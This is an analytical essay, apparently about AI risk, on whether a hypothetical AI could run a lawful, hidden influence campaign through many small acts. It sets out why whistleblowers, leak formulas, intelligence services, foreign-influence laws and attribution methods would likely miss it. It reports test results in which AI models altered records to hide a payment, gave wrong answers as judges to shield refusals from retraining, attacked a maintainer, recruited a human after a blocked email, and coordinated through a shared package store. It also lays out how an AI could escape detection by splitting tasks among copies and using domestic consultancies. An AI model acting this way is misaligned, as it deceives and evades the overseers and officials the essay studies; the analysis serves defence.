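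### What AI tools could add

AI can replace some of the lost attention. *How artificial intelligence is, and isn't, used in local newsrooms* (Cuno-Booth, 2025) reports that some outlets use it to monitor public meetings they can't attend, and many reporters use it to transcribe interviews. Bertrand and colleagues had to build their own software to extract organizations' names from comments and match them to grants. A small newsroom could now give an AI agent every contract and consultation response a public body has published and have it do much of that work.

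This would help most with the search for similar cases, which reporters often skip because it takes so long. A reporter curious about the agency's software could ask for every document that recommends the same data formats, and by the end of the day might have the texts and many of the contracts, but would still not have found the 40 hires.

Checking the results would still be slow. Suppose the AI reads 20,000 documents and flags 1% of them, giving 200 leads. If each lead takes a day of phone calls, checking them all would occupy one reporter for most of a working year. The newsroom could follow up only the strongest 20, but a campaign of inconspicuous acts is unlikely to be among them.

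Phone calls might not settle much either. Johnston could show that Michael Chen did not exist, and reporters who called the Burke Institute's supposed experts learned that some had never heard of it. The 60 consultants in the invented campaign are real, and would truthfully say that they wrote their own advice and that nobody paid them to favor a product. Reporters often get past such answers when an insider leaks information, but these consultants have nothing secret to reveal.

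## Whistleblowers and leaks when few people are involved

Fraud investigators learn of more cases from tips than from any other source. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people misused their jobs to enrich themselves. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of these cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. An AI may be able to run an influence campaign without any human knowing the campaign's purpose, and then nobody would be in a position to send such a tip.

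### How much exposure depends on people who talk

The typical fraud in the study lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
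| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Surveillance | 2% | 6 months |
| Notice from the police | 2% | 24 months |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months |
| Other | 5% | Not reported |

Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21%, vendors 11% and competitors 2%, while 14% were anonymous. Tips were no faster than internal audits, but they found almost three times as many frauds. Organizations with a hotline or other formal way to report caught fraud after 11 months, compared with 17 months for organizations without one.

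The examiners chose which of their own cases to submit, so the study can't show how many frauds nobody reported. It also concerns theft and corruption, which tend to leave signs a colleague could notice. In 89% of the cases the culprits tried to hide what they had done, often by forging or altering documents, but the invented campaign has no forged documents to find.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* examines much larger cases: 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with at least $750 million in assets. Dyck and colleagues read roughly 800 news articles per case to work out who had started each exposure, which was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not the employee Sherron Watkins.

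Excluding the frauds that companies had uncovered through their own internal controls left 152. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, financial analysts about 14%, and the media and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors exposed 10.5% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US market regulator, 7%. Employees expose more frauds partly because they come across evidence in their ordinary work, whereas short sellers have to look for it.

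Financial rewards seem to make employees much more likely to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, but only 14% in all others. The successful claimants in the sample collected an average of $46.7 million.

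Most of the others suffered for speaking up. Of the cases with a named employee, 82% involved an allegation that the company had fired the whistleblower, forced them out or significantly changed their job. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the client, compared with about 15% of those whose clients' frauds came to light some other way. These figures probably understate the usual harm from speaking up, because people who expected to suffer most would have stayed silent.

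### The chance that a secret leaks

The more people who know a secret, the likelier it is that one of them reveals it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this into a formula to test theories such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. Suppose each of *N* insiders has a probability *p* of giving the secret away in a given year, on purpose or by accident. One insider keeps it with probability 1 − *p*. If they act independently, all of them keep it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and so:

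Chance of a leak in one year = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For a period of *t* years, Grimes treats leaks as random events that occur at this yearly rate:

Chance of a leak within *t* years = 1 − e^(−*t* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

If *p* is 1%, the first formula gives 200 insiders about an 87% chance of a leak in a year, and 5 insiders about 5%. The second formula gives only 58% for the 200 because it treats the chance of a leak as the average number of leaks per year. A probability can't exceed 1, so the second formula can't give more than 63% for the first year, however many insiders there are. The two formulas almost agree for small groups. The table below extends the first formula to longer periods by assuming that each year is independent.

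| Insiders | Chance of a leak in 1 year | Chance of a leak in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 22% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 200 | 87% | Over 99.9% |

Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, revised the formula for groups that grow or shrink, but this makes no difference to groups of constant size.

The 1% is only an assumption. Grimes estimated the real rate from three secrets that came out. For each one, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time it came out, and calculated the lowest value of *p* that would produce that chance.

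| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly leak chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mass surveillance of internet users (PRISM) | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 240,000 |
| Denial of treatment in the Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 240,000 |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 |

Even the highest of these rates is about one-fortieth of 1%. At that rate, a group of 200 insiders would have a 5% chance of a leak in a year. But Grimes deliberately counted far more people than could have known the secret, including the entire staff of the National Security Agency. The FBI scandal centered on 28 hair examiners. If they were the only insiders, the same method gives a rate of about 0.4% a year, so 1% looks high but not absurd.

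### Problems with the leak rate

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only exposed secrets, so his estimated rate could be much too high. Grimes accepts that this bias is possible but argues that his generous headcounts more than offset it. One error raises the estimate and the other lowers it, but nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so there is no way to tell which error is larger.

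Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith's argument that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had taken part in the wrongdoing. Edward Snowden, Peter Buxtun and Frederic Whitehurst all worked for the organizations involved and objected to what others were doing. The estimates therefore reflect how often a conscientious colleague finds out more than how often conspirators confess. An AI working through contractors who have never met would have few such colleagues.

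The Tuskegee case is the closest of the three to a lawful influence campaign, because its researchers published their results openly in medical journals. Hagen uses this openness to show how little the case resembles a typical secret plot. The case also shows that people can overlook evidence in plain sight for decades. A campaign may not need to stay hidden for long, since exposure after it has achieved its aim may change little.

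The assumption that insiders act independently is also doubtful. People in the same group often share loyalties and fears, so if one stays silent, the others may too. In the fraud examiners' data, the median fraud lasted 12 months whether it had one culprit, two, or more. If each extra person added an independent chance of a leak, the larger groups should have been caught sooner. But they also stole far more and may have hidden it better.

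Ross points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments of this type can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit anyone. The extreme case is a campaign that one AI plans alone. It has no human insiders, so the formula gives a zero chance of a human leak whatever the value of *p*.

### Witnesses who know only one piece

The invented campaign still involves many people. Consultants write the reports, officials sign the contracts, and 40 recruits take up jobs. They witness single acts, but none of them knows enough about the campaign to expose it. A consultant could describe one contract in full and hand over every email about it without giving an investigator any reason to connect it with the other 399 acts.

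Suppose each act has a different witness, and each witness has a 1% chance in a given year of telling someone that the act seemed odd. That would produce about four reports a year, probably to different people, such as a manager, an editor and a friend. Even if a single investigator received all four and linked them, the pooled signal would be only 0.6 standard deviations.

Criminal groups and intelligence agencies also tell people only what they need to know. But in a human campaign somebody has to give the instructions, and that person usually has assistants, paymasters or a boss. An AI could write 400 separate sets of instructions itself, though it might still need a few people for tasks that require a legal person, such as opening a bank account or serving as a company director. People who did such tasks repeatedly could work out much of what was going on, so they would be the most likely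 human insiders.

A leak can happen by accident, without a whistleblower. An AI that manages hundreds of acts over a year presumably needs some record of them, and anyone who found that record could see them all.

### Who could still notice

The people on the other side of each deal see the most detail. An official who receives two consultants' reports with the same unusual recommendation might ask why. But each of the 30 buyers in the example has only two campaign contracts, and an official who is satisfied with both has no reason to call the other 29 buyers.

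Recipients of the campaign's messages can help if something seems wrong, like the lawyer who forwarded the strange interview request from Acutus. People who suffer harm have a stronger motive to speak up. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Someone who reads an accurate and polite letter to a consultation has no such motive.

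Staff at the AI company can examine the model and may have access to its records. They could become insiders if they noticed that its answers to many customers favored the same software. But *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay about misconduct at AI companies, warns that staff may stop understanding the work in detail as AI takes over more of the research. The people best placed to notice a misaligned model could then know less about what it does.

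Rivals are probably the most promising group. A competing software company would see one public body after another adopt data formats that suit someone else's product. Its list of lost sales would link many of the buyers, so nobody would have to search a million acts. It would also have money at stake, like the short sellers who exposed 14.5% of the large corporate frauds.

A rival's complaint would be easy to dismiss, though. Losing bidders often complain, and they usually lose because the buyer preferred another product. The rival would also tend to blame the winning company, which may be innocent. If the software had no serious competitor, nobody would have a rival's view of the sales.

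### What the law protects when nobody has broken a law

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report a violation, or something they reasonably believe is one. Financial rewards cover even fewer cases. The False Claims Act pays whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers from false claims, and the SEC's program pays them a share of penalties for securities violations. The 60 contracts in the example involve no false claims, so there would be no recovered money from which to pay a reward.

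Some laws do cover lawful conduct:

- The US Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees who report gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority or a serious danger to public health or safety, as well as violations of law.
- The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act covers dangers to health and safety and damage to the environment, whether or not they are illegal.
- The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers acts that defeat the purpose of certain EU rules, even if the acts are not unlawful. Public procurement is one of the areas it includes.

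The European wording fits the example best. An official could argue that 60 properly awarded contracts defeat the purpose of procurement rules because together they shut out competition, but would first have to know about more than one or two of them. In the United States, the law might protect a federal employee who warned that an agency had become too dependent on one supplier, if the dependence was bad enough to count as gross mismanagement.

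California's law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, protects certain employees of AI developers who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A gradual gain in influence over one agency would not meet this definition. An employee could still report that the developer had broken the statute, for instance by failing to follow its published safety framework.

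Broader protection might not produce many more reports. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law that followed the Enron scandal, changed how often employees exposed fraud. Their data ended in 2004, only two years after the law passed, so this evidence is weak. But it fits their finding that rewards matter, and a lawful campaign can't generate rewards.

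### AI models as informants

AI agents might do much of the campaign's work, and some models have reported wrongdoing in tests without being asked. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) placed models in fictional organizations and gave them routine tasks, such as summarizing documents for a meeting, with evidence of misconduct deep in the files. Several models tried to disclose it when they had powerful tools and broad freedom to act.

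Models also sometimes tried to report organizations for plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the models were responding partly to the form of the story, in which an employee finds a secret memo, and not only to the harm. This suggests that models could miss a campaign of lawful acts, which would lack the usual features of such a story. A model that mistakenly reported just 0.1% of a million ordinary acts would also overload investigators with 1,000 false reports.

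Lynch and colleagues tested 13 later models, with 20 runs each, in a scenario where an AI company was about to publish a misleading safety claim. The models sent or tried to send confidential information to outsiders in only 9 of the 260 runs, and no model did so more than three times.

In one simulation, after the system blocked Claude Opus 4.5's email to outside auditors, the model gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee and helped her write an innocent-sounding question for researchers at other companies. Another AI played the employee, but the case suggests that a model without access to outsiders could recruit a human witness.

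In a second scenario, a founder who was closing a startup wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. Models altered company records to help hide it in 119 of 260 runs (46%). Individual models did this in anywhere from none to all of their 20 runs. GPT-5.5 altered records in 13 of its runs, but in another run it warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would make models misbehave, so these rates don't show how often models would do this in ordinary use.

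Other tests found similar inconsistency. Rivasseau and Fung (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, gave 16 models a scenario in which a company would profit from hiding fraud and harm, and most chose to suppress the evidence. *Why did my model do that* describes a model that was editing a funding pitch email when it discovered that the company's main client used the product for mass surveillance. Sometimes the model added a warning for the investors, sometimes it refused to continue, and sometimes it just improved the email.

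Developers mostly discourage models from reporting people to outsiders. OpenAI's rules forbid its models to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. Anthropic's rules ask Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue. This caution is sensible because a mistaken model could seriously harm an innocent person, but it also makes models less likely to act as informants.

*AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes, as a compromise, that AI companies give their models official reporting channels and train them to use these well. It acknowledges that false reports could overwhelm the reviewers. It also argues that reporting is less necessary when a misaligned AI is responsible, because people can inspect and correct the system directly unless it learns to resist. But this works only if someone already suspects the system, and nobody would suspect it in a lawful influence campaign.

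### Why copies of one model might not inform on each other

If an AI used copies of itself for the campaign, the copies might share its aim and so not expose the campaign. Lynch and colleagues found a related effect when they asked models to judge other models' behavior. The judges read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because it would support mass surveillance. The judges only had to say whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no.

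Some judges learned that developers would respond to a "no" by training future models not to make such refusals. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong answer 86% of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a "yes" would count against the refusal, its error rate fell to 17%, although the transcripts and the correct answer were the same. Several Claude models sometimes gave wrong answers even when they could decline.

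Four models from other companies made the same mistake only 1% to 14% of the time. The researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to treat as important, so another company's model might be just as protective of different values. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on copies of a model to report on it. The Claude judges were protecting values that many people would support, but a misaligned model's copies could protect a harmful aim in the same way.

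Shared values would also make the number of copies misleading, just as shared blind spots make the number of watchdogs misleading. If 60 copies each had a 5% chance of reporting the campaign, the chance of at least one report would be about 95% if they decided independently, but only 5% if they all decided alike. The real chance is probably somewhere in between, because GPT-5.5 behaved very differently from one run to the next in the founder's scenario. An AI that relied on many copies would therefore run some risk that one of them would report the campaign.

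It could reduce that risk by telling each copy as little as it tells the consultants. The models in these tests had read files describing a hidden payment or a misleading safety claim. A copy that had seen only one honest bid for one contract would have nothing to report, even if it did not share the campaign's aim.

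## Intelligence services and the search for a foreign sponsor

Intelligence services can intercept messages, follow payments and recruit sources in secret, so they don't have to wait for an insider to come forward. A single service could in principle connect the contracts, hires and texts in the invented campaign. But the law mostly reserves these powers for foreign threats, terrorism and serious crime, and a service looking for political influence usually starts with a state it already distrusts.

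### How a service chooses what to watch

An intelligence service's legal mandate determines what it may investigate. The statute for the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) covers foreign-influenced activities that harm Canada's interests and are "clandestine or deceptive or involve a threat to any person". The statute excludes lawful advocacy, protest and dissent unless they accompany one of the threats it lists. The US law on the Foreign Malign Influence Center, a unit under the director of national intelligence, defines malign influence as a hostile effort by or for the government of Russia, Iran, North Korea, China or any other country the director adds.

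An intelligence service assigns most of its staff, within its mandate, to the adversaries of greatest concern to its government. Officers might watch a diplomat, note whom the diplomat meets or pays, and look into those contacts. Analysts compare the results with other reports, judge what the adversary wants, and say how confident they are in that judgment. If the threat seems serious enough, the service warns ministers, the target or the public.

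An intelligence service that starts from a known sponsor largely avoids the problem of linking separate acts. If a foreign consulate had paid for all 60 contracts in the invented campaign, the payments would connect them, and one intercepted instruction could reveal their purpose without any statistical analysis. If the campaign has no sponsor, the service must search the same million acts as everyone else.

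Investigators can recognize a familiar adversary quickly. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how a month-old account posted two fake videos about a US Senate candidate on X one Tuesday in October. Fifteen bots shared the post at once, and about 12 hours later three large accounts spread one of the videos. Researchers outside government knew those accounts from earlier stories by a Russian operation they call Storm-1516, and they attributed the videos to it within days. Even so, one video had about 857,000 views in its first 24 hours.

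A sponsor with a staff also creates paperwork. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Russian operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. In these reports, the operatives said they ran a fake think tank in Latin America, where researchers who didn't know its real purpose interviewed experts and wrote papers. These researchers were in much the same position as the consultants in the invented campaign. OpenAI learned about them because the operatives wanted to impress their superiors, and an AI acting for itself would have no superiors to impress.

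### What foreign-influence laws require

Governments lobby one another all the time, so most laws on foreign influence allow it if it is open. Australia separates foreign influence, which is open and normal, from foreign interference. When Malcolm Turnbull, then prime minister, announced new laws in December 2017, he drew the line at conduct that was "covert, coercive or corrupt". Other countries draw the line slightly differently.

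| Law | Who must be behind the acts | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act (1938) | A foreign government or party, or a person or company abroad | Political and publicity work by an agent who has not registered |
| Australia's interference offenses (2018) | Chiefly a foreign government or political organization, or a body it controls | Conduct meant to influence politics or government, if any part is covert, deceptive or threatening |
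| UK interference offense (National Security Act 2023) | A foreign power that the acts are for or are meant to benefit | A crime, coercion or misrepresentation meant to affect, for example, how officials do their jobs |
| UK Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (same act) | A foreign power that directs the work | Political influence work that nobody has registered |

A hidden foreign sponsor can turn otherwise lawful acts into a crime. If a foreign government secretly directed the 400 acts in the invented campaign, that secrecy could make anyone who knowingly helped guilty of foreign interference in Australia. The offense would not apply if an AI directed the same acts for its own reasons, however well it hid its role.

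The British offense comes closer to covering patterns of conduct. A prosecutor can argue that a prohibited act was part of a wider course of conduct meant to influence officials. But at least one act must involve a crime, coercion or misrepresentation, and the invented campaign involves none of these.

Registers could help watchdogs by recording links before anyone becomes suspicious. The UK's scheme opened in July 2025, with stricter rules for people working for Russia or Iran. But it depends on people knowing whom they work for, so a consultant who has never heard of the campaign has nothing to register. US law might cover an AI that worked through a company abroad, since such a company counts as a foreign principal, but the AI could avoid this by using American consultancies.

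International law sets an even stricter test. As Toma explains, an act breaks the rule against intervening in another country's affairs only if there is an intent to coerce, a coercive method and a state responsible for both.

Britain's Security Service Act 1989 is an exception to the focus on foreign sponsors. It also gives MI5, the domestic service, the job of protecting the country from actions "intended to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy by political, industrial or violent means". This wording doesn't mention a foreign power, so it might cover an AI that set out to take control of Parliament by political means. It would be hard to apply it to one agency's growing dependence on a piece of software.

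### Two official inquiries

Even when a foreign sponsor is the obvious suspect, there may be no organization responsible for investigating. The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies, found in a July 2020 report on Russia that protecting democratic debate had become a "hot potato" and that no organization saw itself as in overall charge. The government department responsible for disinformation told the committee that it mainly handled broad policy and did not assess or counter hostile states' campaigns. When the committee asked for written evidence on interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, MI5 first sent six lines of text.

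The committee thought the agencies were too cautious about anything to do with democratic politics. It wanted MI5 to lead the operational work, and asked for an assessment of what had happened in the referendum. The government refused, saying it had seen no evidence of successful interference. The committee objected that the government had not looked for any. In 2022 ministers set up a Defending Democracy Taskforce to coordinate the work.

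Much of the influence described in the report was probably lawful. The committee described how lawyers, accountants, estate agents and public relations firms in London had helped extend Russian influence, "wittingly or unwittingly". It could treat their work as a single problem because rich Russians with ties to their government paid for it.

Other countries have had similar trouble assigning the job. David Siman Tov, a researcher in Tel Aviv, told Al-Monitor (2026) that Israel's handling of foreign interference was a "conceptual failure", because the state protects infrastructure but not public debate.

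In Canada, the bigger difficulty was deciding what to do with intelligence an agency already had. Judge Marie-Josée Hogue led a public inquiry into foreign interference in the 2019 and 2021 federal elections. Her final report, in January 2025, found that interference had not changed which party won either election. It also found no "traitors" in Parliament, although a few members' behavior was concerning. An earlier report by a committee of parliamentarians had suggested worse conduct, but Hogue found some of its claims more definite than the intelligence justified.

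A case in the inquiry's first report, from May 2024, shows how secret information can change the meaning of a lawful act. In 2019, CSIS received reports that a bus had taken Chinese students to vote in a Liberal Party nomination contest in Toronto. The party let non-citizen residents vote, so bringing the students there did not by itself break any rule. But according to other reports, some of which arrived only after the election, the students had received false documents and the Chinese consulate had hinted at trouble for their visas and families. Hogue did not decide whether this was true. Officials told the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, about the concerns before the election, and he decided they weren't solid enough to justify removing the candidate.

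Such reports are even harder to turn into court evidence. Canadian prosecutors must give the accused all relevant material, which could expose a source or an intercept. CSIS therefore often gives the police only a lead, and the police must rebuild the case from evidence they can show in public. This takes time, but it can work if there is a forged document or a threatened student to find, and the invented campaign has neither.

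Public warnings also had a high threshold. In both elections, a panel of five senior officials could alert voters only if interference threatened Canada's ability to hold a free and fair election. It issued no alert either time. A campaign to influence one agency would have fallen far short of that threshold.

### The US units that tracked foreign influence

The United States has closed or cut back the main units that brought this kind of intelligence together. In a February 2025 memo, the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and limited criminal charges under the registration law to conduct resembling traditional espionage. The State Department's Global Engagement Center lost its legal authority in December 2024, and the department closed its successor in April 2025. El Financiero's *Elecciones intermedias en EU* (2026) reports that the government has also dismantled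 the Foreign Malign Influence Center, and justified closing both the center and the FBI task force by arguing that they restricted free speech.

Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) pointed out that the US government was pulling back just as AI made influence campaigns faster and more efficient. Federal agencies still collect intelligence on such campaigns, and they briefed lawmakers about Russian activity before the November 2026 midterm elections. The main loss has been staff whose full-time job was to combine reports from different agencies, which is also the work needed to link many small acts.

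Outside researchers filled part of this role until they lost support too. Renée DiResta, who studies propaganda at Georgetown University, worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory until 2024. The observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations before it closed under pressure from Republican politicians. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) explains that platforms could see technical signs of where a network operated, but those signs didn't always show who ran it or whether a government had ordered it. Researchers could look across several platforms, and their evidence sometimes contradicted a platform's account.

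The European Union's diplomatic service found AI tools in a quarter of the foreign disinformation operations it detected in 2025. In *Why Europe's Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won't Stop Russia's Next Move*, Mako (2026) argues that the new European Centre for Democratic Resilience lacks the mandate and technical capacity to keep testing what groups of AI agents could do.

### The agent-run campaigns of September 2026

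On September 18, 2026, the *New York Times* reported on influence campaigns run mostly by AI agents. The Indian Express, which republished the investigation, says US intelligence, technology companies and security experts had all noticed the activity. They concluded that governments were behind the Iranian and Chinese campaigns, and traced two others to private companies in Israel.

The operators used Chinese open-weight models and usually switched off their safeguards. Hundreds of agents then opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. Anews' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) adds that the agents coordinated their messages and interactions. It reports that the campaigns were fairly crude but among the first in which agents ran nearly the whole process.

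The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary people in large American cities. They spread popular memes and anti-Republican views, and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. Nearly 80,000 people followed them in the first half of the year.

More is known about one of the Israeli campaigns because the company behind it answered questions. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, said it had bought about 10,000 social media accounts and used agents to operate about 1,000 of them. Some accounts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's October election, and others opposed him. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, said the company doesn't run influence campaigns and that the work was defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models.

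ynet's *צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין, החשש בארה"ב* reports two further details. Sellek said that the model itself had chosen the topics and the wording, and that in hindsight the company should have told the platforms about the experiment. Meta described the activity as an apparent attempt to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms, and said its automatic systems had removed most of them.

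The other Israeli company remains unnamed. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* notes that the *New York Times* seemed to know about it only from a Meta report the month before.

The Indian Express reports that IntelEye's campaign ran over the summer, but ynet reports that US intelligence and social media companies had noticed it by the start of the year. Because these accounts conflict, it is impossible to tell how long detection took.

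All four campaigns relied on fake accounts, which platforms already look for, and each had a human sponsor. IntelEye's campaign comes closest to an AI acting for itself, since the company says nobody told the agents what to argue. An analyst who asked which politician the accounts were helping would have found no clear answer. The use of a Chinese model could also have led the analyst to suspect the wrong country. Investigators could still trace the activity to a company, but if an AI had set up the operation, there might be no company to find.

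### Whether these campaigns change opinion

A campaign can be large without achieving much. In DiResta's analysis of six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 US midterms, 84% of the networks' tweets (592,333 of 705,864) received no likes. The 2026 midterms passed without major disruption. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that foreign efforts appeared minimal, though one expert warned that some may have gone unnoticed.

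In October 2026, DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* reviewed how propagandists from Iran, Russia, China and elsewhere used AI. According to *The Leaves They Are A'Changing*, a Dog Shirt Daily newsletter that summarizes and quotes the article, DiResta found little evidence that AI-generated campaigns were changing public opinion. AI makes content cheap to produce, but it can't create people whom an audience already trusts. DiResta therefore expects operators to buy, rent or impersonate real identities more often.

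This is good evidence about fake accounts aimed at the public, but less reassuring about a lawful influence campaign. The invented campaign works through real consultants and authors, who already have the credibility that DiResta says AI can't manufacture. It also needs to persuade only the officials who choose the software, so it wouldn't matter if almost nobody else read the texts.

Influence can also work without changing anyone's beliefs. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) presents a study of 11 false stories that Storm-1516 planted about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. One claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewelry. On average, a story accounted for about 8% of all posts on X about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared. Darren Linvill, one of the researchers, said this can matter because policymakers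 may mistake what people are discussing for what they believe. An official who reads 300 favorable texts could make the same mistake.

The researchers could measure this effect because hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before. They counted how often posts used both words before and after the story appeared. Accurate letters about data formats would use the same words as everyone else's letters, so this method would not pick them out.

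### Why these services should stay away from lawful speech

Broader mandates would let intelligence services look for campaigns without a foreign sponsor, but governments have badly misused such mandates. In the 1970s the Church Committee, a US Senate inquiry, found that the FBI had spent more than 25 years looking for communist influence in the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organization. A report in the first year of the investigation said that the organization tended to avoid communists, and nothing the FBI found later contradicted it.

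Searching lawful speech for a hidden sponsor has no natural end, because investigators can always take a lack of evidence to mean that the sponsor hid well. The problem would be worse with AI, since investigators wouldn't need to suggest a motive or a paymaster. A government could claim that an AI was behind almost any movement it disliked, and many of the movement's members would indeed have used AI to write their letters.

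Real foreign campaigns also express opinions that many citizens sincerely hold. In August 2026, X said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, of which 200 posted about American AI and energy policy, including electricity prices and the profits of data-center companies. Many Americans have the same complaints. An intelligence service that collected information on everyone who made these arguments would mostly be collecting it on citizens expressing their own views.

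Some complaints about these programs are unfair. Critics accused the Global Engagement Center (GEC) of censorship by proxy in the 2020 election. DiResta says that documents released by a congressional critic show 15 relevant tips from the GEC, none of which asked anyone to remove anything. She isn't neutral, because she helped run the research partnership at the center of the dispute. Still, passing on tips about foreign state media is very different from keeping files on citizens.

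The limits on intelligence work make a lawful influence campaign harder to find. Services generally have to delete or mask information about their own citizens if it has no intelligence value, and each of the 400 acts would seem to have none. If a service came across all 400 but kept only 40 at random, the pooled signal would be 1.9 standard deviations instead of 6, even if the service later linked those 40 perfectly.

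But most of the acts may be visible without secret powers. In many countries the 60 contracts and 300 texts would be public, or available on request. Anyone who knew that these 360 acts belonged together would have a signal of 5.7 deviations, even without counting the 40 hires. An intelligence service could add evidence of the links between them, for example by intercepting the messages in which the AI arranged the work. Without a suspect, the service would have to search the communications of everyone who bids for a contract or writes to a public agency to find those messages.

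## Attributing a campaign that has no human sponsor

An intelligence service that found the messages an AI used to arrange the 400 acts would still have to establish who or what was behind them. Investigators usually attribute a campaign to a person, a company or a state. If the AI had chosen the aim itself, no such sponsor would exist, and investigators might settle on whoever seemed most likely.

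Nobody has yet documented an AI influence campaign that had no human sponsor. The closest evidence comes from incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026, in which AI agents attacked outside systems or tried to deceive strangers without anyone intending it.

### The usual evidence, with and without a sponsor

Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, sorted the evidence for attribution into three types. Technical evidence consists of traces in computer systems and company records, such as who registered a website. Behavioral evidence concerns how a campaign operates, such as when its accounts post and how they repeat one another. Contextual evidence covers what the messages say, when they appear, and who benefits. Investigators also assess, on legal and ethical grounds, whether blaming someone would be proportionate.

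Microsoft's analysts adopted a modified version, although *An attribution model for influence operations* (Microsoft, 2023) noted that public standards for attribution were still inconsistent. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) tested an updated version on campaigns about Ukraine and made payments a separate category of technical evidence.

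| Evidence | What it usually shows | What remains if no person gave the order |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Who registered, hosted or paid for something | Records of real firms doing ordinary business |
| Behavioral | Methods that match a known group's | Methods with no earlier campaign to match |
| Contextual | Whose goals the campaign serves | A beneficiary who may know nothing about it |
| Legal and ethical assessment | Whether it is fair and safe to name the culprit | Nobody to name, or an innocent person at risk |

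Pamment and Smith's definition of an influence operation assumes that one or more actors planned it. An AI could count as an actor, but attribution evidence is most useful when it leads to someone investigators already know. After the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, for example, analysts searched for alternative websites that kept RT available. They counted a site only if it shared at least two technical signs with RT, such as an internet address and a visitor-tracking code. In the invented campaign, the same search would lead from each consultancy's website only to that consultancy.

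Behavioral evidence depends even more on past cases. Analysts compare a campaign's methods with a catalog of about 391 known behaviors, and a combination they have seen before can point to the group that used it. An AI's first campaign would have no earlier campaign by the same AI to compare it with. If the AI had learned its methods from published reports on Russian campaigns, its own campaign might most closely resemble those.

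Pamment and Smith warn that asking who benefits can mislead, because an operator can make a campaign look like someone else's work. An AI might not need to disguise its campaign this way, because the software company would be the obvious suspect.

Influence is also harder to attribute than hacking. As Pamment and Smith point out, forensic evidence can usually show whether a break-in happened, whereas a campaign's messages blend into legal public debate. Attribution was slow in the 2026 incidents even though the agents left forensic evidence.

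### How two companies traced an attack to OpenAI's agents

In May 2026, OpenAI was training AI agents that it intended to keep separate from one another, but it had given them a shared login for an internal store of software packages. On May 12, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. The next day, more agents began finding such notes and writing their own. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they used the login they had been given and didn't exploit any flaw.

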